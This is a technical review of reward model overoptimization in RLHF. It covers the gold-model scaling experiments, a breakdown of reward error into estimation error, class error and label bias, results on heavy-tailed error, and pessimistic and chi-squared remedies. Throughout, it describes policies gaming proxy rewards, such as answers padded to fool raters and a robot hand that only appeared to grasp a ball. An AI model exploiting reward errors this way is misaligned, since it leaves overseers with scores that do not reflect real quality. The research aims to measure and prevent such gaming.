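# Estimation error and reward misspecification as sources of reward model overoptimization

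## How reward models are trained and over-optimized

Developers can rarely write a formula for what makes a language model's answers better, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers human judges would choose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The answers improve at first, but if the adjustment goes on long enough, they get worse by the standard the developers care about while the scores keep rising. This failure is called reward model overoptimization. It happens because the reward model only approximates the developers' standard, and strong optimization finds answers on which the approximation fails.

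Part of the approximation error comes from having too few human judgements and would shrink if developers collected more. Another part would remain even with unlimited data, because the judges make systematic mistakes or because the reward model cannot represent what they want. Researchers have not settled how much each part contributes to the decline. The answer affects which remedies can work. For example, pessimism, a family of methods that discounts reward estimates where the data leave them uncertain, has guarantees designed for error from scarce data.

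### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI collected such comparisons for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. This stage used about 33,000 prompts, and any two labelers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time.

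To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies the ranking of chess players. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward r, and that the probability of a judge choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73% if its reward is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can show only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged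 zero.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means they look for the reward function that makes the judges' recorded choices most probable. In practice, the training program minimizes a loss equal to the average of −log P(the choice the judge made) over all comparisons. A reward model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, which is the baseline for a model that has learned nothing. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the response the judge rejected. A choice that the model predicted with 95% probability therefore changes the scores much less than one to which it gave 10%.

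The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The fitted reward is the score this model gives after training on a particular finite dataset. The label reward is the score implied by the choices judges would make if they could be asked about every pair without limit, and the intended reward is the score a response deserves by the standard the designers actually care about.

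### Optimizing the fitted reward

Optimization starts from a reference policy, the language model before it is optimized for reward. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that produces actions, and here the actions are the model's responses. The reference policy has usually been trained to imitate answers written by people.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged, and a larger n means stronger optimization against the reward model. Reinforcement learning instead uses an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model's parameters in small steps, making high-scoring responses more probable. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward.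 The penalty grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy, which keeps its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and researchers also use it to measure the amount of optimization. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives an upper bound rather than an exact value. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close when the model seldom produces the same answer twice, which is true of most long responses.

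*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provided early evidence from human judges that this kind of optimization can go too far. Researchers at OpenAI trained a series of summarization models against one reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores ran opposite to their preferences. The paper attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity and to its training data, which contained few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%, but neither figure measures how accurate the model stays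 under optimization.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning reward on both training prompts and new ones, but the reward no longer matches the goal. This distinction holds for the language model, but it doesn't explain why the reward was wrong. One possible reason is that the reward model had itself overfitted a small set of comparisons.

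Not every error in a reward model causes a decline in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so selecting responses by score does no harm. Whether errors do harm depends on whether they favour the responses that optimization selects.

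### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the decline precisely with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already reported a test in which a sentiment classifier replaced the labelers. Gao and colleagues based a whole study on the idea, and most later work on overoptimization starts from its curves.

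The researchers treated the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and called this model the "gold" reward model. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model then generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs. The researchers held back 10% for validation and trained "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining 90,000. They left out two smaller models that did little better than chance. The labels were deterministic, so the response with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred, however small the difference. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random according to the score difference, but the results were noisier.

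They then optimized the language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the proxy score and the gold score side by side. Except in one set of runs, the reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and setting the gold score of the reference policy to zero, they found that two simple curves fit the results:

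Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so the researchers doubt that it holds there. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

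One example prompt from the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy reward model had 12 million parameters.

| n | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
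| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the selected answer is correct. With a hundred, it is a tornado, which the proxy scores far higher and the gold model far lower. Scores for single prompts jump like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### What changed the curves

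Larger proxies did better when the data was fixed at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across all sizes and vary only β, which fell as the proxies grew.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters for reinforcement learning and tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size for best-of-n. The coefficients did not follow as clean a trend with dataset size as with model size, and the researchers proposed no law for data.

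Proxy reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To test whether the small datasets simply provided too few training steps, the researchers compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000. A single pass over 2,000 gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Four passes lowered the loss to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score. The proxies therefore needed more data rather than more training steps. Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to cross the 2,000-comparison threshold, although the researchers note that other internal findings contradicted this.

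A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence and acted like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

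Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, so the gold score rises by only a fraction of the increase in the proxy score. That fraction is the gold variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or one half when the variances are equal. Because it is always positive, this kind of noise can slow the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, for example, a proxy may reward length without limit, even after extra length stops helping. They link this mechanism to β. This is a plausible interpretation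 of the shape of the curves, but the experiment did not test it separately.

### What the design includes and leaves out

The gold model provided both the labels and the final score, so label reward and intended reward were the same. Label bias, the systematic mistakes that separate the two, was therefore zero by construction. The whole decline in these curves arose between the labels and the proxy, without any rater error.

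The proxies' errors have at least two possible sources, which the sweeps do not separate. Each proxy learned from a finite sample, and each was between 2 and 2,000 times smaller than the gold model, so some may have been unable to reproduce the gold scores from any amount of data. More data helped at a fixed model size, which shows that limited data caused part of the error. However, the data stopped at 90,000 comparisons, and nobody fitted a curve to estimate where the improvement would level off. Larger proxies did better with the same amount of data, possibly because they could represent the gold scores more accurately. But they also generally improved faster with each added comparison, so better use of a limited sample may explain some of their advantage.

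*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a recent follow-up, supplies the missing law for data, at least for the height of the peak. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score reached by best-of-n grew roughly like the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. On the square-root curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would add less than a tenth of the gain from the entire 500-fold increase. The trend also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. Unlike a bias shared by all raters, however, random noise averages out as data accumulate, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of label bias either.

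Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out "another source of overoptimization", the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. They studied only the mismatch between the reward model and the labels. Their example of the omitted source is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The riddle is a smaller example. The gold model scored the pothole, the best of 30,000 answers, at 0.55 and the sponge, the correct answer, at 0.48, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as an improvement. Gao and colleagues add that their results might not carry over from this artificial setting to real ones, partly because reward models tend to resemble one another. The proxy and gold models shared the GPT-3 architecture, which may make the gold model easier for the proxy to imitate than a person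 would be.

The rise and fall observed in 2022 still occurs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for a medical model rewarded for satisfying written checklists. The gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. Lambert lists reward models that cannot fit the preferences, reward models that overfit their data, and faults in policy training as possible causes, but calls it an open research question which of these errors produce the failures seen in practice. For errors in the reward itself, experiments can test how much of the decline more preference data would remove and how much would remain regardless of the amount of data collected.

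## Where a reward model's errors come from, and what optimization does with them

To separate the error that more comparisons would remove from the error that would remain, imagine training the same kind of reward model on unlimited data from the same source. Maximum likelihood would then settle on the best-in-class reward, r_F. Of all the functions the model can represent, this is the one that best predicts raters' choices on the kinds of pairs in the data. Placing r_F and the label reward r_L between the fitted reward r̂ and the intended reward r* splits the total error into three parts:

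r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_F) + (r_F − r_L) + (r_L − r*)

The identity is plain arithmetic, because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because each part has its own remedy.

| Part | Name | Cause | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| r̂ − r_F | Estimation error | The dataset is finite | More comparisons of the same kind |
| r_F − r_L | Class error | The model cannot represent the label reward, or the data lie in the wrong place | A richer model or different data |
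| r_L − r* | Label bias | Raters make systematic mistakes | Better raters |

Class error and label bias together make up misspecification, the error that remains with unlimited data.

### What shrinks each part

Estimation error is the best understood of the three. If raters compare the same two responses n times and choose one of them with probability p, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)). This follows from the Fisher information that Liu and colleagues give for reward models, which measures how much information each observation provides about an unknown quantity. A comparison provides the most information when raters are evenly split. If they choose one response 95% of the time, developers need about five times as many comparisons to measure the gap as precisely as with an even split.

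Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this standard error but supports only slightly more optimization. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the KL divergence that developers allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more.

Class error depends on the data as well as on the model. Suppose that unlimited ratings would give answers of 100, 200 and 300 words scores of 0, 1 and 0, and that the reward model can only multiply length by a constant. If the data contain only comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers, training finds a slope of one point per 100 words, and the model scores the 300-word answer two points above the 100-word one. If the data contain only comparisons between 200-word and 300-word answers, the slope is minus one point per 100 words. An even mixture gives a slope of zero. More data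 from the same source would not change any of these slopes. A model that could also learn a curve would fit all three scores from the mixture, but it could not learn where the curve bends from the first dataset alone. Class error and estimation error are hard to distinguish for responses wholly absent from the data.

One way to get different data is to collect fresh comparisons of the optimized policy's own responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k, where β is the coefficient that bends the curve down. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and they expect it to fail once k is large enough.

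Label bias covers only mistakes that raters share. *Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the reward is implicit in the policy. For this setting, *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into a shared component and an individual deviation. The shared component depends only on the prompt and the response, so the implicit reward can include it as if it were real reward. The deviations depend on who the rater is, which is not an input to the policy, so no policy can represent them. They still have some effect on pooled data. If half the raters see a reward gap of 1.4 between two responses and half see a gap of −0.6, their combined choices imply a gap of 0.32, slightly less than the average of 0.4.

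### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three responses. Response A is accurate and concise. Response B contains padding, which raters mistake for thoroughness. Response C is a poor answer of a kind that rarely appears in the data.

| Response | Intended reward | Reward implied by raters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Raters who compare A with C choose C 27% of the time. With only four comparisons, C wins at least three in about 6% of cases. If it wins exactly three, the maximum likelihood estimate of C's reward is 1.1 points above A's, and a policy that maximizes estimated reward picks C and gets 1.0 less intended reward than it would from A. If C wins all four, the estimated gap has no finite value.

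Pessimism handles this case well. With three wins in four, the standard error of C's estimated advantage is about 1.15, so the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.2 points below A. A pessimistic policy uses this lower bound and therefore rejects C. More data would also solve the problem. With 100 comparisons, the chance that C wins even half of them is below one in 100,000.

Raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, but would do so only 40% of the time if they saw through the padding. After 10,000 comparisons, B's estimated advantage is about 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.02. The lower confidence bound is 0.36, so a pessimistic policy still picks B and loses 0.4 of intended reward. With only 50 comparisons, the bound would typically be about −0.17, and a policy that kept A unless it was confident of an improvement would have chosen correctly, though only by luck. A million comparisons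 would raise the bound to almost 0.4, which would strengthen the apparent case for the wrong choice.

The three parts can also cancel. Suppose the reward model receives only the opening of each response, and A and B have identical openings, so it has to score them equally. The intended gap between B and A is −0.4. Label bias adds 0.8 and class error subtracts 0.4, which leaves a fitted gap of zero. Class error therefore offsets half of the label bias, and the fitted reward would get worse if developers gave the model the full text without improving the raters.

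### Disappointment without decline

When a policy selects responses with high scores, it tends to select ones whose scores overestimate the intended reward. These responses may still be better than the reference policy's. Overoptimization also requires the intended reward to fall.

Independent noise causes only disappointment when it and the intended reward are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues use the term regressional Goodhart for selection on this kind of noise. With Z as the noise, the average intended reward among responses with a fitted reward of s is

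E[r* | r̂ = s] = E[r*] + (s − E[r*] − E[Z]) · Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(Z))

The final fraction is the signal's share of the variance in scores. If both averages are zero and both variances are one, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.5 and an average intended reward of 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. The shortfall grows with the number of responses, but the intended reward keeps rising too.

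A developer who knew the variances could remove the disappointment by shrinking each score towards the average. The theory of Aouad and colleagues uses such a fitted reward, equal to the expected intended reward given the data. A policy optimized against this fitted reward earns, on average, the intended reward it predicts. If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. Otherwise, it pulls noisier scores further towards the average, so after four comparisons it would sharply lower C's inflated score. It would barely change B's score, because the calculation assumes that the labels reflect the intended reward.

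Gao and colleagues' formula also holds approximately for noise confined to a narrow range. Their gold scores did fall, so they concluded that the noise broke these assumptions or that some other mechanism caused the fall. The noise could break them by taking extreme values more often than normally distributed noise would, or by varying with response quality.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for many financial returns but not for a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which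 form applies.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects the intended reward from such errors. They proved that if the fitted reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average fitted reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the intended reward has a light tail, the average intended reward of these policies is almost no higher than the reference policy's.

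In the proof, a new policy moves a small amount of probability to extremely high scores. For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The reference policy then scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. If the new policy does so once in a thousand, the average score rises by 1.5 and the KL divergence by 0.013 nats. Scoring above a million once in a million responses raises the average by the same 1.5 but adds only 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), moving the same probability above either threshold would add about one nat. The KL penalty therefore hardly limits rare extreme scores when the tail is heavy, though it does limit them when the tail is light.

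The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, which could still allow real improvement. A bounded reward function prevents the problem but can create other errors. If developers capped a stock-trading agent's reward, for example, the agent would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

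Kwa and colleagues found similar results for a second kind of optimization, which keeps only responses whose fitted reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the intended reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average intended reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a very high fitted reward then usually comes from a large error rather than a high intended reward. The average cannot fall below its starting level in this way, because better responses always have a higher chance of passing the threshold.

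Light-tailed, independent error gives the opposite result. If the intended reward has no upper bound, it grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty. The threshold version requires a stronger condition than light tails: the error's tail must fall off faster than any exponential.

The available measurements suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The reward distributions looked light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial text that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best example they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. However, their search covered a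 tiny fraction of possible responses, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove light-tailed error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its test of a remedy for heavy tails had to use artificially created ones.

### Errors that depend on quality

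If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between the error and the intended reward, meaning that the responses the reward model overrates most may also be bad. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

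Kwa and colleagues' counterexample shows that even a slight dependence between the error and the intended reward can limit the gains from optimization. The intended reward follows a standard normal distribution. For responses with an intended reward between −1 and 1, about two-thirds of the total, the error is normal noise with a larger spread, and for all others it is zero. The error averages zero at every level of intended reward and has a light tail, yet raising the threshold no longer makes the intended reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, the top of the noisy range, because the better responses within that range still pass a high threshold more often. Their conclusion that an unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough to guarantee good outcomes still holds.

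Moving the noisy band to poor responses produces full overoptimization. In the last column of this table, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with an intended reward between −2 and −1, and is zero for all others. In the middle column, every response has independent error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Minimum fitted reward | Average intended reward, independent error | Average intended reward, error only among poor responses |
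|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.21 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 2.68 | −1.26 |

A moderate threshold works better with the uneven error, because most scores are exactly right. At a threshold of 4, however, excellent responses are so rare that about 94% of the responses that pass are poor ones scored too high by chance. Scarce data could cause this pattern even if raters make no mistakes, provided that poor responses seldom appear in the comparisons and their scores are therefore uncertain.

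In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) derives the corresponding result for training with a KL penalty. He writes the reward r̂ as a weighted mix of true quality and a spurious feature. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r̂/λ), up to a constant, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Gans shows that the spurious feature adds a factor at each level of quality, equal to the average of its exponential among responses of that quality. This factor is constant if the feature is distributed the same way at every level, and the policy then still shifts towards better responses. A factor that is larger for worse responses pulls the policy towards them.

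With normally distributed errors, the effects of bias and scatter can be written separately. Let b(v) be the average error among responses with intended reward v, and s²(v) its variance. Optimization multiplies the probability of that group by a factor proportional to

exp( v/λ + b(v)/λ + s²(v)/(2λ²) )

As λ shrinks, the scatter term grows faster than the other two. Suppose there is no bias and the variance falls by 0.5 for each extra point of intended reward. The net pull towards better responses is then 1/λ − 0.25/λ². It peaks at λ = 0.5, falls to zero at λ = 0.25, and is negative below that, so the policy first improves and then becomes worse than the reference policy. Bias can produce the same rise and fall if raters greatly overrate a few unusual responses, because these become common only under strong optimization. So we can't tell from the shape of an overoptimization curve whether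 scarce data or biased raters caused it.

### What the policy exploits is the total error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the loss. They define the residual N as the fitted reward minus the intended reward, whatever the reason for the difference. They then compare the best policy for the intended reward with the best policy for the fitted reward, under the same KL penalty. Their Proposition 3 states that the second policy falls short in intended reward by

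Cov( r*, (e^(r*/λ) / E[e^(r*/λ)]) · (1 − e^(N/λ) / E*[e^(N/λ)]) )

The covariance and the first average are over the reference policy's responses, and E* averages over the responses of the policy optimized for the intended reward. The second expression in the covariance is the difference between the two policies' probabilities for a response, divided by the reference policy's probability. The loss is large when the residual moves probability from responses with high intended reward to responses with low intended reward. Adding a constant to N has no effect because the constant cancels.

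In the earlier example, if the reference policy produces A half the time and B half the time, the average intended reward is 0.8. The residual is 0 for A and 0.8 for B.

| KL penalty λ | Intended reward when optimizing r* | Intended reward when optimizing r̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The weight each response receives depends exponentially on the residual and on 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing exponentially with both, but it cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst responses, and in this example it levels off at 0.4.

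The loss also has a proven upper bound, proportional to the typical size of the residual on the reference policy's responses. Under strong optimization (small λ), this bound guarantees almost nothing even when the average error on those responses is small, because it includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest absolute reward. With m = 1.4, this worst-case value is about 16 at λ = 1 and more than ten trillion at λ = 0.1.

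Proposition 3 describes the best policy for each penalty, but training may not reach that policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that an error can do harm during training even if the best response still scores highest. If a bad response scores above the policy's current average but below the best response, training can stall near the bad response, which slows the improvement in true reward.

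Only the total residual appears in Proposition 3, so two reward models with the same residual lead to the same policy and loss. Suppose one developer collects 10,000 comparisons of A and B from raters who overrate padding, and the fitted reward puts B 0.4 above A. A second developer has raters without this bias but collects only five comparisons. B wins exactly three of them, which happens 23% of the time, and the fitted reward again puts B about 0.4 above A. With λ at 0.1, both developers get a policy that produces B about 98% of the time and loses 0.39 of intended reward.

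The remedies, however, are different. The second developer can collect more comparisons, or use a lower confidence bound, which would put B about 1.4 points below A. Averaging reward models trained on separate samples would also help, because it cancels out errors that the models don't share. None of these steps would help the first developer, who needs raters that can recognize padding.

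## The case that overoptimization is a shortage of data

Most theoretical work on overoptimization assumes that raters choose between responses according to the reward that matters, but that developers have too few comparisons of the relevant responses. On this view, a language model goes wrong when optimization leads it to responses that the comparisons barely cover, where the fitted reward depends largely on chance.

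Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) develop this view in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They ask whether the comparisons lack the information needed to avoid the decline, in which case no algorithm could prevent it, or whether existing algorithms waste information that the comparisons contain. They conclude that the problem lies in the algorithms, and call overoptimization on a fixed dataset "an issue of sample-inefficiency".

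The argument relies on the coverage coefficient C, which measures how well a dataset supports a policy. C is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the policy's own responses. The reference policy has a C of 1. A policy that always gives the same response has a C of 2 if the reference policy gives that response half the time, and 1,000 if the reference policy gives it once in a thousand times.

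An algorithm that simply maximizes the fitted reward might choose any policy that looks good by chance, so its guarantee depends on the largest C among all the policies it could choose. A pessimistic algorithm can have a much stronger guarantee. It does nearly as well as any policy with a low C, even if the data cover most other policies badly.

### Pessimism step by step

Pessimism in its basic form has four steps:

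1. Fit the reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set, which contains every reward function close enough to the fitted one to remain plausible given the data. The set must be wide enough to include the true reward with high probability.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any function in the set gives it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

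The lower confidence bound that rejected response C in the earlier example is a version of this for a single pair.

If the confidence set contains the true reward, no policy's score exceeds its true value. The procedure chooses the policy with the highest score, so that policy's true value is at least the best policy's score. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most the amount the procedure undervalues the best policy. Uncertainty about bad policies doesn't increase this maximum shortfall, because it only lowers their scores.

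Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, the features could be the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, with only the final weights left to learn. Their confidence set contains all weights that predict nearly the same reward gaps as the fitted weights on the pairs in the data. The root-mean-square difference may not exceed a width w. If the comparisons vary in every feature,

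w = K · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

Here n is the number of comparisons, δ is the accepted chance that the set misses the true weights, and K is a constant. The factor γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens, because more of the raters' choices are then nearly certain, and such choices carry little information.

A policy's pessimistic score is its estimated reward minus w·u, where u measures how much the policy relies on features that seldom vary within the compared pairs. For example, if only one comparison in 10,000 varies in some feature, and its two responses differ by one unit in that feature and in no other, each unit of that feature adds 100 to u. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times w·u, where u is the best policy's, and that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant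 factor in the worst case.

### Where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward fails no matter how large the dataset is. In this example, the true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
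| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between Responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between Responses 2 and 3, provides the only information about the first feature. Response 2 wins it 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood typically gives the first feature a positive weight, so the policy picks Response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0 compared with Response 4. The average loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

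A pessimistic policy that measures rewards relative to Response 3 avoids this. Response 4 differs from Response 3 only in the second feature, which nearly all the comparisons measure. Responses 1 and 2 also depend on the first feature, so they receive a large penalty. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

The example depends on every additional comparison going to the same pair. If the comparison between Responses 2 and 3 made up a fixed share of the data, it would be repeated as the data grew, and maximum likelihood would eventually recover. Zhu and colleagues regard Gao and colleagues' curves as an observed case of the same failure. That is plausible, although the proxies' limited capacity may also have contributed.

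### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

Developers can't search the confidence set of a large neural network directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty used for InstructGPT is a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues reply that this penalty is too weak, since it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

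Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples, and the other half to the reference policy's usual response. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.8 nats and its C is about 250. If the reference policy produces the rare response only once in a million samples, the divergence rises to 6.2 nats and C to about 250,000.

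C is the better measure of uncertainty because it limits how far errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e be the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gaps between pairs of responses from the reference policy. If each pair instead has one response from a new policy and one from the reference policy, the average error is at most e√C, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Huang and colleagues therefore subtract βC from the reward, where β is the penalty weight and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. C equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, so this is a chi-squared penalty. With the penalty, a policy can be overrated by at most e√C − βC, which never exceeds e²/(4β), however far the policy moves from the reference.

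The penalty also holds back good policies. If the policy that developers hope to match has coverage C*, the total loss is at most roughly

e√C* + βC* + e²/(4β)

This is smallest when β = e/(2√C*). Since e shrinks like 1/√n, the best penalty weight does too, so with a hundred times as many comparisons it is a tenth as large. C* is unknown in practice, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from data. A weight proportional to 1/√n can be set without knowing C*, but the bound on the loss then grows with C* rather than √C*.

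### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues apply the penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats β·log z as the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt, where z is the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), uses β·(z + log z) instead. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which they keep so that the policy can still be trained without a separate reward model. They also clip large reward gaps.

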